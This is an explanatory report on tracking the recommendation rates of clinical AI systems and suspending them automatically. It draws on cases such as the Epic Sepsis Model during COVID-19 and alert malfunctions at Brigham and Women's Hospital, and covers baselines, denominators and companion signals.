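# Monitoring shifts in clinical AI recommendation rates and suspending the system automatically

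## What recommendation-rate monitoring and circuit breakers do

Hospitals run artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read patient records and recommend actions to clinicians, such as checking a patient for sepsis or arranging a follow-up visit after discharge. Recommendation-rate monitoring counts how often such a system makes a given recommendation and compares the count with its normal level. A circuit breaker automatically restricts or suspends the system once a preset condition is met. Monitoring and a circuit breaker are useful together because the count can change suddenly when a data feed breaks, the patients change or a supplier updates the model, and clinicians keep receiving the recommendations until a person or an automatic mechanism stops them.

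The Epic Sepsis Model version 2 is a typical system of this kind. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs, and prompt fluids and antibiotics reduce deaths. Epic Systems, a US company, built the model into its electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes, the model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. When the score reaches a threshold chosen by the health system, a warning appears on the clinician's screen. By Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the model in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

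In this report, an alert is a recommendation or warning that the AI shows to clinicians about a patient, and an alarm is a signal that the monitor sends to the system's operators. The monitor tracks the flag rate, which is the share of eligible patients (or patient-days) for which the system issues a given recommendation.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The sepsis model takes 66 features of a patient's record as inputs and returns a score. The outcome, whether the patient develops sepsis, becomes known later. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, from prior probability shift, a change in how common the outcome is. Concept shift is a change in the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. These shifts often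 occur together. For example, a winter with more infections makes sepsis more common and also leads to more fevers and fast heart rates in the records.

Output drift is a lasting change in the distribution of a system's scores or recommendations relative to its baseline. A fixed model computes its score only from the inputs, so output drift must come from changed inputs or from a change to the system itself, such as a new version or a different threshold. A pure concept shift, in which only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, therefore causes no output drift. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in a hospital that adopts new treatment guidelines. The guidelines change what a patient's medication history implies about later blood pressure, but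 the model still gives the same chart the same score, which is now wrong.

Some input shifts also have little effect on the outputs. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts hospital admission, and in mid-2023 its monitor detected a shift in one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. In a retrospective simulation described in *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the shift would have changed the absolute risk score after 18 months by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about 1% of them. A monitor that counted only recommendations might well have missed the shift.

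A change in the flag rate doesn't by itself show a malfunction, which means that the system isn't working as designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists faulty logic, incorrect medical content, interface problems and conflicts between alerts as the usual causes of malfunctions in alerting software. But a change in case mix, the make-up of the patient population by illness, severity and setting, can change the flag rate just as much while the system works as designed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled as COVID-19 reached the hospitals.

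### Why operators watch the outputs

Ideally, a hospital would monitor accuracy, but that requires confirmed outcomes, which often arrive late. A model of 30-day survival needs 30 days of follow-up before anyone can check its predictions. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, conclude that waiting for measured performance to fall is impractical for outcomes such as death, and that harmful data shifts have to be detected without outcome data.

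*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) estimates how late outcome data delays the detection of drift. A simulated classifier handled 300 observations a day while the data drifted in steps of about 1.7 days. A detector was set to fire if precision, the share of positive predictions that prove correct, fell by more than 5%. It lagged several steps behind when outcomes arrived a week late and never fired when they arrived a month late. The second result is partly due to the design, since the simulation covered only 20 steps, or about 33 days, but a month of undetected decline would still be a serious problem on a hospital ward.

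Treatment also changes the outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the prediction is counted as wrong. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes how this distorts performance measures for a model that predicts hospital readmission. If clinicians tend to treat the patients with high predicted risk, the observed positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome) comes out too low, and the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who stay free of it) comes out too high.

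So a useful model can appear to decay because clinicians act on its predictions. The reverse also happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models whose use harms patients even though their measured performance holds up after deployment. Withholding predictions for a random subset of patients would give an unbiased estimate of performance, as Feng and colleagues noted in 2022, but it raises an ethical difficulty.

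Monitoring a model's outputs can use each score as soon as the model computes it. Later treatment cannot change that score, although it can change the same patient's next score 15 minutes later. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study from September 2026, applies this kind of monitoring to AI readings of chest X-rays. Its charts track "over-finding" and "under-finding" for each finding, adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

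Recommendation rates are only weakly linked to the performance the hospital cares about. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 sources and found only six that reported monitoring outputs, one of which tracked how often the model fired. It describes the relation between such indirect signals and actual performance as "highly unpredictable". In an unfavourable case from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without outcome data gave a reliable signal.

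### From count to suspension and back

At a fixed interval, the monitor calculates the flag rate by dividing the number of flagged patients by the number eligible. It compares the result with the baseline, which is the rate's recorded normal level and variation. The rate always varies somewhat. Hospital quality teams call the predictable part common-cause variation, and they call variation from an unexpected change in the system special-cause variation. They tell the two apart with a control chart, which plots a statistic over time with limits that normal variation should rarely cross. The monitor raises an alarm when the flag rate crosses a limit.

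Tight limits produce more false alarms, which are alarms triggered by normal variation, while wide limits lengthen the detection delay, the time or number of patients between a change and the alarm. Operators summarise both with the average run length, the mean number of checks before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change.

In the scheme described in the 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues, an alarm starts an investigation, and people then decide whether to correct the model or suspend it. A circuit breaker trips, meaning it restricts or suspends the system, as soon as a preset condition is met, without waiting for that decision. The condition may be the alarm itself or something stricter. The argument for acting first rests on a view set out in the 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues, that monitoring should minimise patients' exposure to a faulty model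 as well as estimate how its performance has changed. Waiting for a decision after an alarm can prolong that exposure.

Some recent designs already use fixed thresholds to make decisions. *AEGIS*, a governance framework published in October 2026, was tested on successive versions of a sepsis classifier. A drift score of 0.90 counts as major drift and triggers an alarm. For safety, a version must have a sensitivity of at least 0.65 on a fixed test set to be accepted.

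After the circuit breaker trips, clinicians rely on a fallback, such as an earlier version of the model, a simple rule or usual care, while operators look for the cause. Before restoring the alerts, operators can run the system in shadow mode, recording its outputs without showing them to clinicians, and check that the flag rate and, where possible, the accuracy have returned to an acceptable level.

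### What determines the flag rate

A flag rate mixes correct alerts with false ones, and a short derivation separates them. Prevalence is the share of patients who develop sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone, so 1 − specificity is the share whom it flags wrongly. Every flagged patient either develops sepsis or does not, so by the law of total probability:

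P(flag) = P(sepsis) × P(flag | sepsis) + P(no sepsis) × P(flag | no sepsis)

which is the same as

**flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)**

Epidemiologists use this identity to correct surveys that rely on imperfect tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it the same way.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports real values for the sepsis model. The study covered 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston between 16 August and 31 October 2024, with an alert threshold of 25. The model ran in shadow mode, so clinicians' reactions to it could not distort the results. In live use, those reactions could distort the results in either direction. Early treatment may prevent the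 predicted sepsis, while an alert may prompt a body fluid culture and antibiotics, which are two of the three elements in the study's definition of sepsis.

Prevalence was 3.3%, sensitivity 62% and specificity 87.6%. Of every 1,000 hospitalisations, 33 involved sepsis. The model flagged about 20 of these and about 120 of the other 967, an overall flag rate of 14%, with roughly six false alerts for each true one. The hospitals had about 415 hospitalisations a day, so the expected number flagged was about 58 a day. In the table, one quantity changes at a time, except in the last row, where two change.

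| Scenario | True flags per 100 | False flags per 100 | Flag rate | Flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 2.0 | 12.0 | 14.0% | 58 |
| Prevalence doubles to 6.6% | 4.1 | 11.6 | 15.7% | 65 |
| Specificity falls to 80% | 2.0 | 19.3 | 21.4% | 89 |
| Sensitivity halves to 31% | 1.0 | 12.0 | 13.0% | 54 |
| Sensitivity halves, specificity slips to 86.5% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 14.1% | 58 |

A steady flag rate is poor evidence that a model is sound, because the rate depends mostly on false positives. Since 96.7% of patients do not have sepsis, a one-point fall in specificity raises the flag rate by 0.97 points, while a one-point fall in sensitivity lowers it by only 0.033 points. If the model's sensitivity halved, the hospitals would see about four fewer flagged patients a day. That drop is smaller than the chance variation in a daily count of 58, which has a standard deviation of about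 seven if patients are independent. A very small loss of specificity at the same time would cancel the drop entirely.

A large rise is more informative. If the rate climbs to 21.4% with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the identity gives a prevalence of 18%, more than five times the measured figure. That is hard to believe outside an extraordinary epidemic, so the model is probably flagging more patients without sepsis. Similarly, a fall in prevalence alone cannot bring the rate below 12.4%.

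The reported flag rate may be too low because Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Some patients with sepsis may have crossed the threshold earlier. If all the missed ones had, the true flag rate would be about 15.3%. The choice of unit affects PPV even more, which was 14.5% per hospitalisation but about 4% per prediction over time.

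The table also holds specificity fixed as prevalence changes, but in practice specificity can vary with the mix of patients. In the same study, it was 99.2% for patients under 34 and 67.8% for those over 69. The identity gives flag rates of about 1% and 35% for these groups. If the share of hospitalisations involving patients over 69 rose from 24% to 35%, the overall rate would reach about 17% with no fault in the model, a larger change than doubling prevalence alone produces. Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out, so *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable totals can conceal drift within vulnerable populations.

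Differences between hospitals follow the same pattern. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four health systems so that sensitivity was 60%. Their prevalence and specificity figures imply flag rates of about 19% at the University of Michigan, 15% at Oregon Health & Science University, 8% at Emory and 5% at MetroHealth. Oregon had the most sepsis, 6.4% against Michigan's 4.1%, but a lower flag rate than Michigan because its specificity was 88% rather than 83%.

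*From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the original Epic Sepsis Model alerted on 18% of hospitalisations at a large academic centre and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Version 2 at Michigan has almost the same implied flag rate but misses 40% of patients with sepsis. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in their patients and methods, but alert counts would hardly have distinguished the two models.

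## Cases in which clinical alert rates shifted

The best-documented rise in the alert rate of a deployed clinical AI came in spring 2020, when the first wave of COVID-19 reached US hospitals. The best-documented falls happened earlier, in alerts generated by simple if-then rules, which hospitals used long before machine learning. There are still few published cases from newer systems.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in the first wave of COVID-19

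In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses complained that it was alerting too often. The pause came between three and four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalisation. Karandeep Singh, who headed the health system's committee on clinical AI, recalled in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable".

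Wong and colleagues (2021) checked whether the alert counts supported what the nurses had said. They took the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020, and numbered the weeks relative to the first case of COVID-19. They applied an alert threshold of 6, which Michigan used on its wards, and counted each patient at most once a day, so the last column of the table is a flag rate per patient-day.

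| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 days before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

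The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% between the third week before the first case and the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%.

The falling census explains part of the higher share. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and patients admitted for planned operations seldom trigger a sepsis alert. A week after the first case, the number of alerts had not risen, but the share had, because there were about 1,200 fewer patients. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day while the census fell to 6,634, the share would have reached 14.4%, and the other six points came from additional alerts.

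Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to the cancelled operations and to the remaining patients being sicker. Larger hospitals generally saw an increase, while smaller ones varied more. The rise appeared across four health systems, so a local fault at Michigan is unlikely to explain it.

The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra alerts were correct. The model may also have performed worse on patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data, and Singh mentioned this kind of dataset shift as a second possible cause. Even correct alerts could have been a problem, because hospitals had built their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and staff on a ward full of very sick patients have little time to answer warnings about them. The study also did not follow patients after the pause, so it can't show whether pausing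 was the right choice.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to hospitals that run the model today, because the second version outperformed the first on every measure in the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues.

### Four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures in the outpatient record system that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had developed itself. The software was at fault, and the patients had not changed. The alerts followed fixed rules, but a learned model depends on drug codes, software upgrades and outside services in much the same way.

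One rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered the reminder. New patients didn't, but they weren't due for it until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect during the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. In February 2013 one of the researchers was demonstrating the system and found that the reminder did not appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the fault the next day.

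After this discovery, the team plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and inspected the graphs by eye. They saw at once that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had dwindled and stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while the reminders for children aged one, three and four continued as usual. Somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying any values. The software evaluated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could not apply to any child. Somebody later removed the conditions, and neither change appeared in the log that staff were supposed to keep. The fault had begun and ended before the investigators knew of it, and they had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

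The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade included a small change meant only to make the code easier to maintain, but the change caused reminders to appear for the wrong patients, often several times. A healthy two-month-old boy's chart showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. In the other, a reminder was meant to suggest aspirin or a similar antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't taking one. It relied on a separate service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After a server restart, a database fault made that service return an empty list, so the reminder appeared for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin.

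| Malfunction | Duration | Estimated effect on alerts | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test on amiodarone | 39 months | 9,774 missing, 29% of those expected | Chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test at age two | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Graphs of past counts |
| Reminders after the upgrade | A few days | 859,182 too many, on top of 380,835 expected | User reports, immediately |
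| Antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 69,592 too many, on top of 24,751 expected | User reports, almost immediately |

Wright and colleagues estimated the missing and excess alerts by fitting a linear model to the counts from normal periods, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends, and comparing its projections with the actual counts. The figures overstate the number of patients affected because the system generated the same reminder again whenever a new user opened the chart or someone edited it.

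### How common such malfunctions are

Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a hospital's clinical software, to find out whether other hospitals had the same trouble. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changed codes were the most common contributing factors, each named by 18 respondents. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and six from reports on how the alerts were performing. None was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

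The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to answer. The survey supports the claim that malfunctions occur well beyond one hospital, but it can't provide a reliable malfunction rate.

Later studies covered more hospitals and commercial software. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined how often 226 alerts fired in Oregon. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites, most of which used systems from Epic, Cerner or Allscripts. They collected cases through 92 interviews, an online survey, and searches of alert counts and the comments clinicians leave when dismissing an alert.

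| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Rule designed correctly but built wrongly | 14 |
| Rule designed wrongly | 11 |
| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 |
| Defect in the record software | 10 |
| Error in moving the rule between test and live systems | 7 |
| Changed values or units | 6 |
| Failure of an external service | 4 |
| Displayed text not matching the rule's logic | 3 |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 |
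| Shared component changed for another rule | 1 |

A monitor that tracks only changes in the flag rate would have missed many of these malfunctions. In 37 of the 68 cases, the rule had never worked properly in live use, so its faulty count would have become the baseline. In 17 cases, the alert appeared for the right patients but showed the wrong text or action, or slowed down the record system, so the count would have looked normal. Some of the sudden steps, spikes and dips that the researchers found in the alert counts were deliberate changes rather than malfunctions, such as when staff switched off an alert outside its season.

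Users reported 37 of the malfunctions, while reviews of alert counts found 17. Neither figure shows what an ordinary hospital would detect. Interviews favour user reports because they can turn up only malfunctions that somebody already knows about. But the researchers also searched at least a year of alert counts from each of five record systems, which few hospitals did routinely.

### Machine-learning and language-model systems

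Accounts published between 2024 and 2026 seldom describe a sudden shift in the output of a live machine-learning system. One of the clearest examples comes from Mayo Clinic, whose radiology department has released 17 of its own image-analysis algorithms. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weekly runs of two algorithms dropped to zero. One, which maps nerve pathways in brain scans and averages 29 runs a week, stopped because the description attached to the scans had changed and the routing software no longer recognised them. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving images after a change in technical architecture.

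Staff noticed both failures from control charts and a weekly email of run counts. They repaired the routing for the first algorithm and retired the second because an alternative model was available. Staff were tracking runs rather than recommendations, but a model makes no recommendations when it doesn't run.

Mayo's monitoring also picked up a sudden rise in how often users accepted, rejected or sent back the results of an algorithm that measures body composition. One new user caused the rise, with no change in the model or the patients. The user wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm and was responding to the wrong entries in the list.

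At the University Hospital of Bern, clinicians complained that BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care, gave frequent alerts immediately after admission. *A global log for medical AI* reports that records from 212 admissions confirmed this, with 16.5% of all alerts occurring in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about the same alert rate in that hour as those who remained stable, so the early alerts did little to distinguish the two groups. The hospital now withholds these early alerts.

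The same records showed a failure that clinicians could not see. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the mean predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last laboratory result grew from under two hours to more than 22. BEACON had partly learned to treat recent testing as a sign that clinicians were worried, so without new results its score fell regardless of the patient's condition. The developers had expected some such effect, but their earlier evaluation left out the time points with missing measurements, where it is strongest. This was a lasting flaw rather than a shift in the flag rate, but if a laboratory feed failed, the same mechanism would probably lower many patients' scores at once, and alerts would taper off without warning.

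Alert rates can also change slowly, which is harder to notice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis on successive years of data from two hospitals. At one hospital, all three alert rates rose gradually even though the conditions had not become more common, and the share of false alerts also grew. This was probably because staff were recording more observations per patient. At the other hospital, the rates stayed level. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, also cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time.

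There is even less evidence on language models. At the University of California San Diego, a language model answers questions about patients' charts for a mandatory report on sepsis care. *A global log for medical AI* reports no sign of data shift over 89 days, but the trial covered only 60 patients, and the model doesn't advise anyone on treatment. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics in which reviewers judged a language model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%). That figure doesn't show whether the rate was changing.

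Developers catch some failures before they can affect alert counts. *Performance Degradation between Development and Deployment of a Predictive Model* (2025) describes a deep-learning model for predicting bloodstream infections in hospitalised children. On historical data, the model ranked a child who developed an infection above one who did not 97% of the time. In validation before clinical use, that figure fell below 60% (chance is 50%), partly because the live data differed from the training data.

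The shortage of published cases is weak evidence that shifts are rare. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that hospitals often monitor radiology AI through informal feedback and occasional audits, and these methods can miss a change. Reports to regulators don't show how common shifts are either, because they don't include how many times each device was used, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out. In 2016, the Brigham researchers, who studied ordinary alerts, found only two earlier reports of comparable malfunctions, both more than 20 years old, but 27 of their 29 survey respondents said they had experienced one.

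### Who noticed, and who stopped the alerts

Clinicians can see and question a wrong alert, such as a mammogram reminder on a baby boy's chart, but they have nothing to report when an alert fails to appear. One hospital in the 2018 collection used an outside service to judge whether imaging orders were appropriate, and for four days a faulty connection blocked the service's replies. No clinician complained, but automated monitoring caught the failure because the rule's alerts had dropped from more than 1,000 a day to none.

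Simple counting would probably have caught the lead-test failure just as easily, since that reminder also stopped completely. The amiodarone failure would have been harder to catch this way because the reminder never stopped and declined over years.

Repairs can also be slow after users complain. Users reported the antiplatelet fault almost immediately, but the wrong suggestions continued for the 19 days the hospital took to find the cause and fix it. Wright and colleagues were also surprised that users often knew about malfunctions of which the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware.

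When hospitals withdrew alerts, people made the decision. Within 10 days, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia removed a new interruptive alert, which clinicians had to answer before they could continue. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (Ferro, Tobias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alert appeared 1,866 times in five days and that clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time. The alert had gone through a phased design process with several committees, but the review afterwards found gaps in testing and monitoring.

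Michigan's pause was also a human decision, prompted by nurses' complaints rather than a preset limit on the flag rate. The average rate across the 24 hospitals had reached 15% by the second week after the first case, at least a week before Michigan acted. Bern's rule for the first hour withholds alerts automatically, but it isn't a circuit breaker because it applies to every new patient whether or not the alert rate has changed.

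## Choosing what to count and setting the baseline

The way a hospital counts recommendations determines which failures its monitor can detect. In *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, a sepsis model run on the records of 17,441 hospital stays alerted on 3,532 of them, or 20%. Those stays contained 2.39 million patient-hours, so the model alerted on one new patient for every 676 patient-hours. Both figures are correct, but comparing one hospital's rate per stay with another's rate per patient-hour would show a very large difference even if both systems alerted equally often. An operator has to decide what to count, and over what unit, before collecting a baseline.

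### Alerts, patients or scores

The number of alerts is a good measure of the load on clinicians, but it can change for reasons unrelated to the model. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, for instance, alert counts rose when more users opened the same chart. Counting each patient once removes that effect.

Operators can also track all the scores, including those too low to cause an alert. Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe such a monitor in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. It tracks Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care and runs about 80,000 times a day. The monitor plots each day's scores for the past two weeks on an ordinary scale and, because most scores are close to zero, on a logarithmic scale too. It then compares the two weeks of scores with those on the training data, using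 means, standard deviations and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

If many patients' scores on the Epic model rose from 10 to 20, the flag rate at a threshold of 25 would stay the same, but a plot of the scores would show the change. The test's P value is a poor trigger at Mayo's volume of more than a million scores in two weeks, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. Operators should look at the size of the difference.

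The flag rate is least informative when a system adjusts its own threshold to hit a target. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built at New York University's health system that hides reminders about shingles vaccination when clinicians are likely to ignore them. The system retrains the model every day and resets the threshold, aiming to hide half of the reminders. In a six-week pilot it hid 44%. If the scores drift slowly, the threshold follows them and the hidden share stays near its target, so the operator needs to chart the threshold as well.

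### The denominator

The flag rate can be a share of all patients in the hospital (the census), patients eligible for scoring, or patients the model scored. The table compares the three rates in a hypothetical hospital with 400 patients, 300 of them eligible.

| Situation | Flagged | Share of census | Share of eligible | Share of scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 42 | 10.5% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
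| Data feed fails for 100 eligible patients | 28 | 7.0% | 9.3% | 14.0% |
| Hospital admits 100 more ineligible patients | 42 | 8.4% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

The broken feed doesn't change the flag rate among scored patients, even though a third of eligible patients are no longer scored. The flag rate across the whole census does fall, but it also falls when a hospital opens a maternity ward that the model doesn't cover. Eligible patients are usually the best denominator. Their flag rate is the share scored multiplied by the flag rate among those scored (here 66.7% × 14% = 9.3%), so an operator who records both factors can see which one changed.

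Wong and colleagues used the hospital census as the denominator in their study of the first COVID-19 wave, when the loss of elective patients was enough by itself to raise the flag rate. A fixed list of eligible wards would not have prevented this, since surgical patients are eligible too. Only calculating the rate separately for each type of patient distinguishes a change in the patient mix from a change in how often similar patients are flagged.

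### Repeat alerts

A patient's score that hovers around the threshold may cross it many times in a day. Wong and colleagues counted at most one alert per patient per day. Roberts, Akbar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Sepsis Alert System at a Veterans Affairs Medical Center*, excluded a second alert within 24 hours. If the day ends at midnight, alerts for the same patient at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. count as two under the daily rule and one under the 24-hour rule. Either rule works as long as nobody changes it partway through monitoring.

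Many hospitals also mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. A longer muting period reduces the number of displayed alerts even if the model has not changed. The monitor should therefore count threshold crossings in the stored scores, and the operator can count displayed alerts separately to measure workload.

Muting can also hide important alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on the second version of the Epic model. Without muting, the model ranked a patient who would develop sepsis within eight hours above one who would not in 62% of comparisons. With muting, it did so in 53%, little better than chance. The researchers think that early false alerts silenced later ones closer to the onset of sepsis.

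### The time window

A flag rate per hospital stay isn't final until every patient counted in it is discharged. Someone admitted yesterday may cross the threshold tomorrow, so the rate for the most recent days looks too low. A rate per patient-day is complete at midnight, which makes it more practical for daily monitoring.

Patient-days have their own complication, because the chance of an alert depends on how long the patient has been there. In the data of Tuttle and colleagues, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. If 2.3% is typical of later predictions, the overall share would be 3.4% when a tenth of predictions come from the first two hours and 4.6% when a fifth do. A surge of new arrivals could therefore raise the rate by a third even if the model is working as designed. Counting new and established patients separately avoids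 this.

The length of the window determines how much of the variation is due to chance. If patients are independent, the standard deviation of a flag rate *p* among *n* patients is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the three Boston-area hospitals in that study, with a per-stay rate of 14% and 415 hospitalisations a day, the standard deviation is as follows.

| Window | Hospitalisations | Standard deviation of the flag rate |
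|---|---|---|
| One hour | About 17 | 8 points |
| One day | 415 | 1.7 points |
| One week | 2,905 | 0.6 points |

An hourly rate is useless for detecting a rise from 14% to 17%, but it can show that the system has stopped flagging patients altogether. If the system normally flags 58 patients a day, spread evenly around the clock, the chance of it flagging none in a given three-hour period is less than one in a thousand. Using a short window to detect outright failure and a daily or weekly one to detect smaller shifts adds little work, since both use the same stored scores.

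Short windows also pick up routine interruptions. According to Mayo's error log for August 2019, all of Control Tower's messages failed between 1:45 and 6:00 one morning during a nightly database refresh. An hourly baseline has to allow for such gaps.

### Splitting by unit, site and patient group

A hospital's overall flag rate can stay level while errors in two parts of the hospital shift their rates in opposite directions. For example, a lost feed of vital signs could halve the flag rate in the emergency department on the same day that a miscoded laboratory unit raises it on the wards.

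| Unit | Patients | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| Wards | 300 | 30 (10%) | 50 (17%) |
| Total | 500 | 70 (14%) | 70 (14%) |

Each unit's change is more than three standard deviations, so it would be visible on that unit's own chart. Similarly, the failure of the lead-test reminder in Boston was visible only in the count for two-year-olds.

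Splitting the flag rate into very small groups makes it noisy. On a ward of 20 patients, a 14% flag rate has a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points, and each extra chart can raise more false alarms. It makes sense to split by site, by broad type of unit and by a few patient groups whose normal rates differ widely.

An operator can standardise the total flag rate to remove the effect of changes in the mix of groups. This means multiplying each group's current flag rate by that group's share of patients in the baseline, then adding up the results. In the earlier example, the raw rate rose from 14% to about 17% as the share of patients over 69 grew. The standardised rate would have stayed at 14%, because the rate within each age group hadn't changed.

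### Companion signals

The share of eligible patients scored is the easiest measure to track alongside the flag rate. Mayo's monitor plots how many times the model runs each day, and a count of zero points to a fault in the data pipeline or the model's software environment. The monitor also plots how often each of the model's 126 inputs is missing.

Input charts can reveal a fault before the flag rate moves. Faust and colleagues noticed that the number of troponin tests, which measure damage to the heart muscle, was gradually falling. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the training data. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input.

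The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, helps show whether the alerts are useful. If the flag rate and the override rate rise together, the extra alerts are probably unwelcome, whether or not they are correct. But the override rate also depends on who is on duty. Chen and colleagues found that individual clinicians responded to between 0% and 92% of their shingles reminders, so a change of staff could shift the average substantially.

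### Agreement with other models

Another companion signal is how often independent models agree with the one in use. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford to monitor AI that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It consists of five neural networks of different designs, trained for the same task on 18,370 public scans. Each network gives its own yes or no for a scan, and the agreement level is the share of the five that match the main model's answer. The method doesn't require access to the main model's internal workings, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product.

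The team tested it on 2,919 scans, 45% of which had a bleed. A commercial model cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration had analyzed all of the scans.

| Agreement of the five networks | Main model right | Main model wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

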